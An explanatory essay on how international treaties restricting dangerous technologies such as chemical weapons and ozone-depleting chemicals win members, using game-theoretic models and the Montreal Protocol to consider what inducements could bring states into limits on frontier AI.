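# How international agreements restricting dangerous technology attract members, and what would attract them to limits on frontier AI

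## What is a state asked to give up, and what can it be offered for joining?

International agreements on dangerous technology are treaties in which states give up or limit technology they could otherwise build, own, sell or use. The best known cover nuclear weapons (the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968), chemical weapons (the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993) and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer (the Montreal Protocol of 1987). Membership is voluntary, so a government will join only if it expects to do better inside than outside. Since 2023, some researchers, campaigners and governments have called for international controls on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Such controls would achieve little if the states able to build those systems stayed out. A holdout is a state whose absence matters because it has, or could get, the restricted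 capability.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (official British text, Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), concluded in 1969 and in force since 1980, sets the rules for joining treaties. Its central principle is consent. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for an outside state without that state's agreement, and Article 35 requires agreement to a duty to be express and in writing. Because no legislature stands above states, a majority of them cannot impose a treaty on the rest.

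States can sometimes be bound by rules they never agreed to. A treaty rule can become customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty, but custom usually grows out of long practice, which a new technology lacks. The UN Security Council can also impose duties, as it did in 1991 when it ordered Iraq to dismantle its chemical weapons. But the United States and China, the two states that matter most for AI, can each veto the Council's resolutions, so this route would not work against either of them.

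Joining usually takes two steps. A government first signs, which for most major treaties does not yet bind it. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, signing shows a willingness to continue with the process and obliges the state in the meantime to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state then consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, normally by depositing a formal document with the treaty's custodian. The interval gives the government time to pass the necessary laws and win approval at home, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Some states sign but do not ratify. Israel, for example, signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and has still not ratified it.

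A state that did not sign a treaty can often join later in a single step called accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention this way in 2013. Used loosely, "accession" means joining by any route. A state that has joined is a member, or a "party" in treaty texts.

Most treaties with many members enter into force only after a fixed number of states have consented, and some also require that states of a certain category be among them. Such a rule, called a minimum participation clause, protects early joiners from being the only states bound by the restriction. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications and took effect on 29 April 1997, 180 days after Hungary deposited the 65th.

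Weapons treaties generally include a clause that lets members leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires three months' notice. Where a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the members intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires at least twelve months' notice. An easy exit makes joining less risky for a state, but it also makes the other members' promises less reliable.

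Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also limits how governments may recruit members. It voids a treaty that a state concluded under a threat or use of force contrary to the UN Charter. It covers only force, so governments can still use money, trade pressure and promises of protection, which are the main subject of what follows.

### What a restriction costs

The most obvious thing a state gives up is the capability itself. When the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the United States had about 33,600 tonnes of chemical agent to declare and Russia about 40,000. Destroying such stocks is also slow and expensive. The United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the latest deadline the treaty allowed, even with extensions. A state with no stockpile gives up less, but it still loses the option of building one if a neighbour becomes threatening.

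A state may also lose commercial income, and how much it loses depends on how easily the dangerous use of a technology can be separated from the profitable one. For chemicals, the two are fairly easy to separate. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts substances into three schedules. Those in the first have few or no uses outside weapons, and a member may hold no more than a tonne of them. The third covers substances such as phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and industry now uses in bulk. Companies may go on making these, subject to declaration and inspection, so the chemical industry could accept the treaty.

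Frontier AI is harder to sort into civilian and military uses, because the same general-purpose model that a company sells to offices may also worry a defence ministry. Anthropic, a leading American developer, withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks, and later released a scaled-back version to the public, according to the Persuasion essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Safeguards may separate the two uses to some degree after training, but a limit on training itself would restrict both.

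Members also lose secrecy. Treaties with serious verification (checks that members are keeping to the agreement) let foreign inspectors into places that governments and firms would rather keep closed. Verifying an AI treaty could be even more intrusive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with mandatory audits of models, information security and developers' internal governance, under a network of national AI safety institutes with authority to pause development. A state that joined such a treaty would expose some of its companies' most valuable trade secrets, and perhaps hints of what its military can do.

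Finally, a state that joins risks that others will cheat. If it keeps its promise while a rival secretly breaks theirs, it ends up worse off than if nobody had promised anything. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in 2017, but the nerve-agent poisonings of Sergei Skripal in 2018 and Alexei Navalny in 2020 suggest that it had kept some undeclared weapons. Inspections reduce this risk, but they require members to give up more secrecy, so negotiators have to balance the two. States that stay out pose a related problem, since they can benefit from the added safety without accepting the limits.

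States would give up very different amounts by joining. Most could not train a frontier model today, so a limit on training would take little from them beyond the distant option of doing so. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, describes China as the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability. If that is right, the states that would give up the least are the ones whose membership matters least, and an offer that brings in a hundred governments may not attract the United States or China.

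### What a state can get in return

Governments have used five main kinds of inducement, and each has at least one well-known example from an existing treaty or the bargaining around one.

| Inducement | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable access | Gives members technology or help that they can withhold from everyone else | States that forgo nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty get a claim to help with civilian nuclear power |
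| Trade limits on non-members | Makes staying out more expensive | The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts exports of listed chemicals to non-members |
| Side payments | Cover what joining costs a state, in money, goods or help | A fund under the Montreal Protocol pays developing countries' costs of replacing ozone-destroying chemicals |
| Security assurances | Promise not to attack, or to help defend, a state that gives up a capability | The United States, Britain and Russia gave Ukraine assurances in 1994 as it gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its soil |
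| Status or a voice | Gives a state rank, or a part in decisions | The Chemical Weapons Convention sets aside seats on its executive council for members with large chemical industries |

A restriction bundled with any of these is a package. Most of them need to be excludable, meaning that members can keep them from outsiders, because a benefit that outsiders enjoy anyway gives them no reason to join. Fewer AI accidents worldwide, for example, would benefit outsiders too. Trade limits instead take something away from outsiders. They are compatible with the rule of consent, since members formally restrict only their own exports and imports and the outsider acquires no duty, though it may feel it has little choice.

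An inducement written into the treaty is public and available on the same terms to every state in a given category. It is also slow to change, because under the Vienna Convention's default rule an amendment does not bind a member that has not accepted it. This offers some reassurance to a state unsure whether the benefit will still exist in ten years.

Other inducements come from one or a few governments in a separate deal. The promises to Ukraine, for example, were in a memorandum separate from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty it was joining. These deals can be tailored to a single holdout and can include subjects unrelated to the weapon, such as sanctions or a trade agreement. (Making a deal on one subject depend on a deal on another is called issue linkage.) Sponsors also give less in total, since they offer inducements only to states that would otherwise refuse. But a later government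 can drop these deals more easily, and other states may notice that reluctant states got better terms than early supporters.

### What limits on frontier AI would cover

Developers train an AI model by running very large amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers and changing those numbers until the network performs well. They measure the processing power this takes, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a regularity researchers call scaling laws. Most proposals for an international agreement therefore start from a training-compute threshold, a limit on the number of operations used to train one model.

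Governments have already set thresholds for training compute, but these trigger oversight rather than limit training. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) as posing systemic risk, and a Biden administration executive order, since revoked, imposed reporting duties above 10²⁶. The international proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' review mostly set lower thresholds, between 10²¹ and 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range. Above these thresholds, some proposals would require safety evaluations before development continues. Others would reserve training above a second threshold for a single international laboratory, and one would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Leading developers have already passed that level, so the ban would require them to train with less compute than they do now.

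The lower the threshold, the more organizations and states the treaty would affect. A high threshold would affect only a handful of companies in very few countries. A threshold of 10²¹ would reach universities and small firms in many states that have no prospect of developing a frontier model, and each of those states would need some reason to accept the treaty.

Compute thresholds have known weaknesses. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, so a fixed threshold gradually lets through more dangerous models. One treaty proposal has members review the threshold at least once a year, and some researchers would revise it as often as every couple of months. No parliament can ratify amendments at that pace. A workable treaty would probably have to let a committee change the threshold, so states would be agreeing in advance to limits they have not seen. Researchers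 also disagree about whether to count compute that developers use after the main training run to enhance or operate a model. Scaling laws describe a pattern in past results that may not continue. Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these weaknesses and present thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that need closer examination.

A restriction could instead forbid a line of research. The *Persuasion* essay calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. A restriction could also forbid certain military uses. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Both kinds of rule are hard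 to check from outside, because research can consist of a few people and some code, and a weapon with a human in charge may look just like one without.

This is why so many proposals focus on advanced chips, the specialised processors that supply most of the compute for AI. Scholefield and colleagues repeat an earlier description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable." Others can detect large data centres by their size and heavy electricity use. Sellers can refuse a buyer because chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain. Inspectors can count the chips and estimate how much training they could support. Finished models and algorithms have these properties to a lesser degree, since anyone who obtains the file can copy it.

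A treaty could both limit chips and offer them as a reward for joining, because suppliers can withhold them. Washington already uses chips as leverage without a treaty. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, over Chinese objections, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media report. Controls on shipping alone would not stop a customer from renting processing power over the internet from a data centre abroad.

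### The AI agreements that exist

As of late November 2026, no known treaty obliges states to limit frontier AI development. The closest thing to a binding AI treaty is a Council of Europe convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Twenty states and the European Union had signed it by October, but only the EU had ratified it (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). Beyond that, there are non-binding principles and declarations, a US-Chinese dialogue, and proposals such as the UN framework convention on AI safety that Singapore put forward in September (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

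## When does joining pay?

A state can stay out of a treaty and still be safer because others have accepted its limits. Economists call this free-riding. A government may therefore want a treaty to succeed but prefer not to join.

Much of the theory comes from the economist Scott Barrett. His *International Cooperation and the International Commons* starts from the fact that no authority above states can enforce a treaty between them. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning its members do better by staying in than by leaving. Most of his cases are environmental, but the reasoning applies to any restraint that burdens one state and benefits many.

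### Free-riding among ten states

In a simple example, ten identical states each decide whether to give up a technology. A state that gives it up loses 5, in whatever unit its government uses to weigh gains and losses, but its decision benefits every state, itself included, by 1. A state that gives up the technology alone has a net loss of 4. If all ten give it up, each loses 5 and gains 10, for a net gain of 5.

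Every government would prefer universal restraint to none, but no government has a reason to take part. If the other nine restrain themselves, a state that stays out gets 9 and gives up nothing, while a state that joins gets 10 but gives up 5. Joining leaves it 4 worse off, just as it would if nobody else had joined. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

A treaty can help a little, because members can decide together. If six members restrain themselves, each gets 6 and gives up 5, for a net gain of 1. If one of them left, the other five would only break even and might well stop, and the leaver would then lose its gain of 1. A treaty with six members could therefore last. But the four states outside it would get 6 each without giving anything up, and none of them would join, because a seventh member would net only 2.

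Larger benefits can make this worse. If each act of restraint were worth 3 to every state, two states could profit by restraining themselves together, and they would continue even if a third member left. So no third state would stay, even though restraint by all ten would now be worth 25 to each. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would bring the largest gains. Only stiff penalties would deter free-riding in such cases, and governments often cannot credibly threaten them.

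### How access creates a tipping point

Now suppose the treaty gives only its members access to something, such as each other's civilian technology, that is worth 1 to a state for every fellow member. A state that joins when *k* others are already in gets 1 from its own restraint and *k* from access, and loses 5, so its net gain is *k* − 4. It breaks even when there are four other members and gains only when there are at least five.

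| Other states already in | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining, without access | Payoff from joining, with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

There are now two stable outcomes, one in which no state joins and one in which every state does. A state that joins when there are no other members loses 4, while a state that joins nine others gains 5. Members would leave a group of three, but the remaining states would join a group of seven. The tipping point is the membership level at which a state starts to gain by joining.

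Access has turned an enforcement problem into a coordination problem, in which each government wants to join if enough others do. Barrett (2016) considers this a great improvement because he thinks the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination.

Coordination can still fail, because the first few states to join would lose if no others followed. A minimum participation clause removes that risk, so that "a country can't lose by signing" (Barrett and Dannenberg 2019, *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*). If the treaty binds nobody until six states have ratified it, a government that ratifies early gives up nothing while it waits. Once the sixth ratifies, every member is better off inside than outside.

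The clause does not stop free-riding by itself. Without access, six states would join and the other four would each get 6 without contributing anything. With access, a seventh state gets 8 by joining and 6 by staying out, so it joins, and the remaining three have even more reason to do the same.

A clause requiring all ten states to join may not be a substitute for access. Any refusal would be meant to block the treaty, but the other nine states would still gain 4 each by going ahead, so they would be tempted to rewrite the clause. The holdout can foresee this and refuse anyway.

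### A state with higher costs

Real states differ in how much restraint costs them. It might cost one of the ten 12 rather than 5, because that state has a large industry to protect or a hostile neighbour. If the other nine have joined, it would gain 10 by joining (1 from its own restraint and 9 from access) at a cost of 12, so it stays out unless somebody pays it more than 2.

The nine members can afford a payment of 3, because the holdout's restraint is worth 1 to each of them, or 9 in all. Together they would be 6 better off, even before counting any access to the new member's technology. They can afford it only because access makes up for most of what the holdout would lose by joining. Without access, the holdout would want more than 11, which exceeds the 9 that its restraint is worth to them. A package of access and money can therefore bring in a state that money alone would not.

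Side payments create their own free-rider problem, because each member would rather the others paid. Barrett argues that when members must also have a reason to keep paying, compensation by itself adds almost nothing to what a treaty can achieve. If rich countries promise to pay poor ones for their restraint, something still has to make the rich countries keep that promise.

Members may also quarrel over how to divide the gains. In *Climate Clubs*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015) gives the example of three countries that share a gain of 300 equally but can change the split by majority vote. Two of them could vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could then tempt one of the two away with a better offer, and this could continue without end. He therefore leaves side payments out of his proposal, apart from suggesting that the poorest countries might be exempt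 from its obligations.

### When members would carry out a threat

This section has so far assumed that members lose nothing by withholding access. In practice, they often already sell the technology, so refusing a customer loses them money. A holdout will take a threat to withhold access seriously only if it believes that members would accept that loss.

A member would gain 1 a year if the holdout joined. If the member would lose 0.5 a year by refusing to supply the holdout, it may well carry out that threat. If it would lose 1.5 a year, the holdout can expect it to give way, because the loss exceeds the gain. Even then, a short refusal might be worthwhile if the holdout joined and stayed in for many years, but the member would have to be confident that the holdout would give in quickly.

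A threat may fail even when members would lose little by carrying it out, because they can free-ride on each other's refusals. In the ten-state example, a holdout that would lose 5 from restraint would still gain by joining if only five of the nine members refused to supply it. Any one member could keep selling and leave the embargo to the others. But if five members did this, only four would be refusing, and the holdout would no longer gain by joining.

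Barrett expects bigger threats to be generally less credible, since a heavier punishment usually does more harm to the countries imposing it. The exception is when punishing a country that stays out also protects the members. If members stop producing something, production may move to countries outside the treaty (leakage), which gives members their own reasons to ban trade with those countries. Barrett thinks this is the main reason the Montreal Protocol's trade threats were credible.

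### Participation, compliance and depth

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, sets three requirements for an effective treaty. States have to join it, members have to comply with it, and the treaty has to make them change their behaviour substantially. The last requirement is usually called depth. He thinks it would be easy to design a treaty that met one or two of these requirements, but that changing a treaty to meet one usually makes the others harder to meet.

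The ten-state example shows how deeper restraints can discourage participation. Suppose negotiators double the restraint, so each member's restraint costs it 10 and is worth 2 to every state, while access is still worth 1 per fellow member. Joining now pays only if all nine other states are members, whereas before it took five. If negotiators triple the restraint, joining never pays. They could add a heavier penalty for staying out, but members who fear they might one day face it may insist on weaker obligations.

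Penalties also have to apply to members that cheat, or states could join just to escape them. Barrett argues in his earlier article that a treaty that can deter states from staying out can also deter cheating, because the worst a cheating member can do is behave like an outsider. This assumes that the other members notice the cheating, which is doubtful for weapons or software that a state can hide.

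Barrett's example of failure is the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized countries between 2008 and 2012. The cuts it required averaged about 5 per cent. The United States signed but never ratified it. China and India joined but did not have to cut their emissions. Russia's limit was set at its 1990 emissions, although by 2005 it was emitting almost 29 per cent less than that. Russia could sell the unused allowance, known as "hot air", to countries that were over their limits.

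After the United States pulled out of the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests and land as a condition of ratifying. They got it, which kept them in the treaty but reduced the emissions cuts it required. Canada still did not comply. Its emissions in 2005 were 30 per cent above its limit, and it left the treaty in 2012.

Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was weak. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. This would be binding only if members ratified an amendment, which they had not adopted when Barrett wrote. The country also had to impose the penalty on itself. It could offset the penalty by demanding a looser limit before agreeing to join the next period, or postpone it by missing its target again.

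Barrett contrasts this with the World Trade Organization (WTO), where the injured party punishes the violator. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and WTO panels ruled against it. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European tariffs were due to start.

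A treaty can also have nearly every state as a member and still achieve little. Kyoto's parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, had almost universal membership and perfect compliance by Barrett's account, but it did not require anyone to reduce emissions.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposed a climate club that would use a trade penalty to get countries to join. Each member would keep a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions, for example $25 a ton, through a tax or tradable permits. Members would also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making them, because the tariff's purpose is to make staying out expensive.

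He tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, each pursuing its own economic interest. He tried 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 with eleven tariff rates from zero to 10 per cent. The results depended heavily on both:

| Carbon price per ton | What it took to bring regions in |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | A tariff of about 2 per cent or more brought in every region |
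| $50 | A tariff of 5 per cent or more achieved over 90 per cent of the possible gains |
| $100 | Even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region |

No region joined at any carbon price when the tariff was zero. Nordhaus also started the model with a coalition of the countries that had binding Kyoto targets, with no penalty for leaving, and it collapsed every time. A $100 carbon price makes the club harder to sustain for the same reason that a deeper restraint is harder to sustain among the ten states. Membership becomes more expensive, while the tariff costs an outsider the same as before.

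He calculates that a modest tariff would make joining worthwhile for the United States. With a carbon price of $25 and the other high-income countries already in, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off if there were no penalty for staying out. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off inside than outside. Of the $52.3 billion difference, $15.6 billion is trade losses that it would avoid by joining. The other $36.7 billion is what it would gain by charging the tariff on imports from countries still outside, and this gain would disappear if everyone joined.

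The tariff avoids the usual problem with threats, at least in the model, because it benefits the countries that impose it. When a large economy taxes imports slightly, foreign sellers tend to lower their prices to keep their customers. The Niskanen Center's *Potential challenges to a climate club* is more sceptical, noting that import tariffs generally raise prices at home and make the economy less efficient. If a club's tariffs did hurt its own members, those members would be more likely to drop them.

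Retaliation is a bigger problem. Nordhaus assumes that states would first change international trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid outsiders from answering with their own. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that such a promise would hold, since a country usually holds back from imposing tariffs only because it expects others to respond in kind. They allow retaliation in their own model and get this tipping point:

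*k* = (N − 1)/2 + (α − β) / 2(b − c)

Here N is the number of states, α is what a state gives up by restraining itself, and β is the benefit each state gets from one state's restraint. A state therefore gains α − β by free-riding. The term b − c is how much better off a state is trading freely with a partner than in a trade war with it.

In the ten-state example, suppose outsiders respond to the club by giving access only to one another. The formula gives 4.5 + 2 = 6.5, so joining is worthwhile only once seven other states have joined, rather than five. With retaliation, the tipping point is always above half of the other states, so a government that thinks each of the others is equally likely to join or stay out would find it safer to stay out.

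They also point out that Nordhaus used a computer algorithm to find stable coalitions. The algorithm can show that a full club would hold together once it existed, but not that real governments would manage to form one.

A more recent paper, *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour 2025), estimates that a climate club could achieve between 33 and 68 per cent of the ideal global cut in carbon emissions, depending on whether its founders are the EU alone, the EU and the United States, or those two and China. Every country complies in all three cases, so the shortfall must come from asking less of members. By contrast, the paper estimates that adding carbon border taxes to existing tariffs would deliver only 3.4 per cent of what ideal carbon pricing could. Such taxes charge for the carbon in imported goods but do not penalise a country for staying out of the club.

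All of these are models, and Nordhaus presents his results as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal. He also warns that tying climate policy to trade could damage an open trading system that took decades to negotiate. The models support the fairly limited conclusion that a penalty can bring states into a treaty of moderate depth if the founders are large and outsiders do not retaliate too strongly.

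### When linking two subjects helps

A climate club is a form of issue linkage because it makes trade depend on climate policy. The idea appeals to politicians. In 2018, for example, French president Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly that countries should sign no more trade agreements with powers that did not respect the Paris climate agreement.

Trade is useful for this because trade commitments are easier to enforce than a shared restraint. If one country raises its tariffs, its partner can raise tariffs against that country alone, but a state that responds to a free-rider by no longer restraining its own technology also hurts every state that kept its promise.

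In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, linkage can work only if a government values free trade with all the other states more than free-riding. In the ten-state example, access to nine partners is worth 9 and free-riding saves 4, so linkage could work. If access were worth only 0.4 per partner, or 3.6 in total, a state would rather lose access than accept the restraint. The threat would then put trade at risk without securing the restraint.

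Even when the stakes are high enough, a failed attempt can leave states worse off than before. If all ten already give one another access and nobody restrains itself, each gets 9. Linking access to restraint raises this to 14 if everyone joins. But if the states split into five members and five outsiders, and each group trades only within itself, each member gets 4 and each outsider still gets 9. The members would lose half their trade and still bear the burden of restraint, and the states would have a trade dispute on top of their original disagreement.

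Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with students at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five. The students voted on whether to link two games or keep them separate. The instructions did not mention trade or public goods. In some groups, a single vote imposed linkage on everyone. In others, linkage needed three or four votes out of five, and those who voted for it had to cooperate if it passed. Each version had 20 groups.

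When the trade gains were high, 19 groups tried linkage under the single-vote rule, and 15 of them coordinated very successfully. Another 19 tried it under the majority rule, and almost all succeeded. When the trade gains were low, all 20 groups tried linkage under the single-vote rule, but fewer than half succeeded. Under the majority rule, three-quarters of the groups tried it and succeeded. The majority rule made players slower to attempt linkage but more likely to make it work, and left them better off overall.

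The experiment gives some reason to combine a trade penalty with a minimum participation clause, so that the penalty starts only when enough states have joined for it to work. But five students with identical payoffs are weak evidence of how governments would behave, since governments differ in size, wealth and how hostile they are to each other.

States also care about who sets the terms. Barrett warns that enforcing a treaty with broad trade restrictions may simply provoke a trade war if outsiders consider the treaty unfair.

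### When one holdout can undo everyone's restraint

The ten-state example assumes that benefits are additive, meaning that each state's restraint helps a little whatever the others do. That assumption is false for some dangers. A country where a disease still circulates can reinfect countries that have eliminated it, so eradication depends on the least successful country, which economists call a weakest-link problem.

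Frontier AI could be either kind of problem, depending on the danger. The risk of accidents probably grows with the number of developers, so each state's restraint would help somewhat. An uncontrolled superintelligence could threaten everyone regardless of who built it, so restraint by nine of ten capable states might only delay the disaster.

To turn the example into a weakest-link problem, suppose that each state gets 10 if all ten restrain themselves and nothing if even one does not. Each state still gives up 5 by restraining itself. A state can no longer free-ride, because staying out would destroy the benefit. It gains 5 by joining if the other nine join, even without access, but it would expect to lose 5 if it thought even one of them would stay out. A clause requiring all ten to join would now be credible, because the other nine would have no reason to go ahead without the tenth.

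Threats to withhold access would also be more credible. The last holdout's accession would now be worth 5 to each of the nine members, so a member would have good reason to withhold access even if doing so lost it 1.5 a year. But the holdout would also have more bargaining power. A state whose restraint costs 12 would still need only a little over 2 to make joining worthwhile, yet the other nine would together gain 45 from its accession. It could demand far more than its actual costs, and other states might start to exaggerate theirs.

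This assumes that the holdout suffers along with everyone else. If it expects a military or commercial advantage worth 8 from being the only state with the technology, it will prefer that to the 5 it would get by joining. The United States and China may each see advanced AI this way.

States may also not know how many of them must show restraint to prevent a disaster. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) examines this combination of catastrophe, coordination and uncertainty for the climate. In the ten-state example, suppose the number needed is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. Each additional state that restrains itself raises the chance of averting the disaster by a tenth. Since averting it is worth 10 to each state, one more state's restraint is worth 1 to each on average, but the state that restrains itself still gives up 5. Without access, a state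 that joins therefore loses 4 however many others are in, and free-riding returns.

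## Do trade limits on non-members bring states in?

Some treaties restrict trade with states that stay out, though no climate club of the kind Nordhaus proposed exists. The Montreal Protocol bans its members from trading ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bans trade with them in some chemicals that could be turned into weapons. Both bans are much narrower than the tariff he proposed on all imports from non-members. Nearly every state has joined both treaties, but it is hard to tell how much the trade limits contributed, because both treaties also offered other benefits and some treaties without trade limits have attracted almost as many members.

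### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989. It first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans, and halons, used mainly to fight fires. Article 4 restricts trade with non-members, and its rules came in by stages. From 1990 members could not import these chemicals from non-members. From 1993 they also could not export the chemicals to non-members, or import products containing them, such as refrigerators, from non-members. Negotiators had also planned to ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. Barrett reports that experts judged this not feasible, and members never adopted it.

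A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol would lose its foreign suppliers of CFCs and many of the foreign buyers for its refrigerators. Members had little to gain by breaking the ban on trade with non-members, because the treaty limits each member's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A member could not escape its limit by closing its own plants and buying CFCs abroad.

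Article 4 lets members trade with a non-member as though it had joined, if they agree that it is complying with the treaty and it supplies data to show this. The ban therefore penalises a country for how it treats the chemicals rather than for refusing to sign. This exemption also helps reconcile the ban with world trade law. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023) argues that trade limits on non-members should mirror the limits members accept among themselves, since they might otherwise count as discrimination or protectionism.

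A looser exemption can remove the pressure to join. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste also bans trade with non-members, but it lets members make separate agreements with them if the environmental standards in those agreements are no lower than the convention's. The United States has such agreements with Canada and Mexico, among others, and has never ratified the convention.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time than rich countries to reach the same end point. A country qualified for the extra time if it consumed less than 0.3 kg per person of the chemicals the treaty originally covered when the treaty took effect. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023), a World Bank working paper, counts 147 members with this status and 51 without it. Rich countries had to stop consuming CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.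 For methyl bromide, a pesticide that members added later, the dates were 2005 and 2015.

### What China and India held out for

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. Both used few CFCs, but their large populations were about to start buying refrigerators. If China's 1.1 billion people had each come to use 0.3 kg a year, the country would have consumed 330,000 tonnes annually, nearly a third of world consumption in the mid-1980s.

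Both governments argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay for the solution. They wanted a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to substitutes, and access to the technology for making them, which a few companies in rich countries owned. At a meeting in London in June 1990, the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. They also promised to transfer the technology on fair and favourable terms. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Rich countries pay into the fund in proportion to their United Nations dues, and according to Barrett they had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

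The timing suggests that money mattered more than trade. The trade ban and the longer deadlines had been in the treaty since 1987, and for three years neither country joined. Both joined within two years of the members' promise to pay. But India joined about six months before the ban on exports to non-members was due to start in January 1993, so the ban may have influenced its decision too. The ban may also have reduced the amount members had to pay, because a government that expects to lose its suppliers if it stays out is in a weaker position to demand more money.

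South Korea is a more likely example of a country that joined because of trade. It exported refrigerators and cars with air conditioning to treaty members and joined in February 1992, the year before the ban on such products took effect.

### Barrett's case for the trade threat

Barrett considers the trade ban the main incentive for countries to join and comply. He argues that members never had to impose it because the threat was enough, and he rates it above the WTO's penalties for that reason. This slightly overstates the case, because the ban on imports from non-members took effect in 1990, when China and India had not yet joined, though the largest producers of CFCs had. But no major country chose to stay out and accept the ban.

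In his own article, Barrett gives other reasons why the treaty might have succeeded. Ozone depletion harms every country, mainly through deaths from skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. If a state's own health gains exceed what it pays for substitutes, it has a reason to act whatever other states do, and free-riding is much less of a problem. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to develop and sell the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market when it closed the old one. Barrett calls these starting conditions "unusually favourable", though he still thinks the treaty's design made a huge difference.

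These explanations fit rich countries better than poor ones. The United States and Western Europe had the companies that would sell the substitutes, and they could easily afford to switch. China and India would mostly have had to buy from those companies. For them, the fund and the extra years offset a real expense, and the trade ban made it less attractive to keep using the old chemicals. The ban probably had most of its effect on countries like these, but they were also offered money, and nobody can observe what they would have done with only the ban or only the money.

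The Montreal Protocol's universal membership does not settle whether its trade provisions brought states in. It became the first environmental treaty that every state had joined when East Timor ratified it in September 2009, and De Anzizu presents this as a result of the trade provisions. But the UN climate convention, which required no emissions cuts, has nearly every state as a member without a trade ban.

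### Evidence from the ozone amendments

Members have added chemicals to the Montreal Protocol through amendments, which each country must ratify separately. A country that has not ratified an amendment counts as a non-member for the chemicals it covers. For example, a country that ratified the original treaty but not the London Amendment of 1990 could trade CFCs with members but not trichloroethane, a solvent the amendment added. Governments therefore faced the threat of a trade ban several times.

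Most of them took years to respond, as the averages that Lundberg and colleagues report show:

| Agreement | Average years to ratify, rich countries | Average years to ratify, developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Original Protocol (1987) | 4.67 | 6.93 |
| London Amendment (1990) | 4.42 | 7.83 |
| Copenhagen Amendment (1992) | 5.43 | 7.92 |

The last countries did not join the 1990 and 1992 amendments until 2012. Either many governments had little trade in the newly controlled chemicals to lose, or they did not expect members to apply the ban strictly. The latest amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Its ban on trade with non-members does not start until 2033, yet more than 160 countries had ratified it by 2025. Some may have been planning ahead, but a penalty that far off is unlikely to be the main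 reason they ratified.

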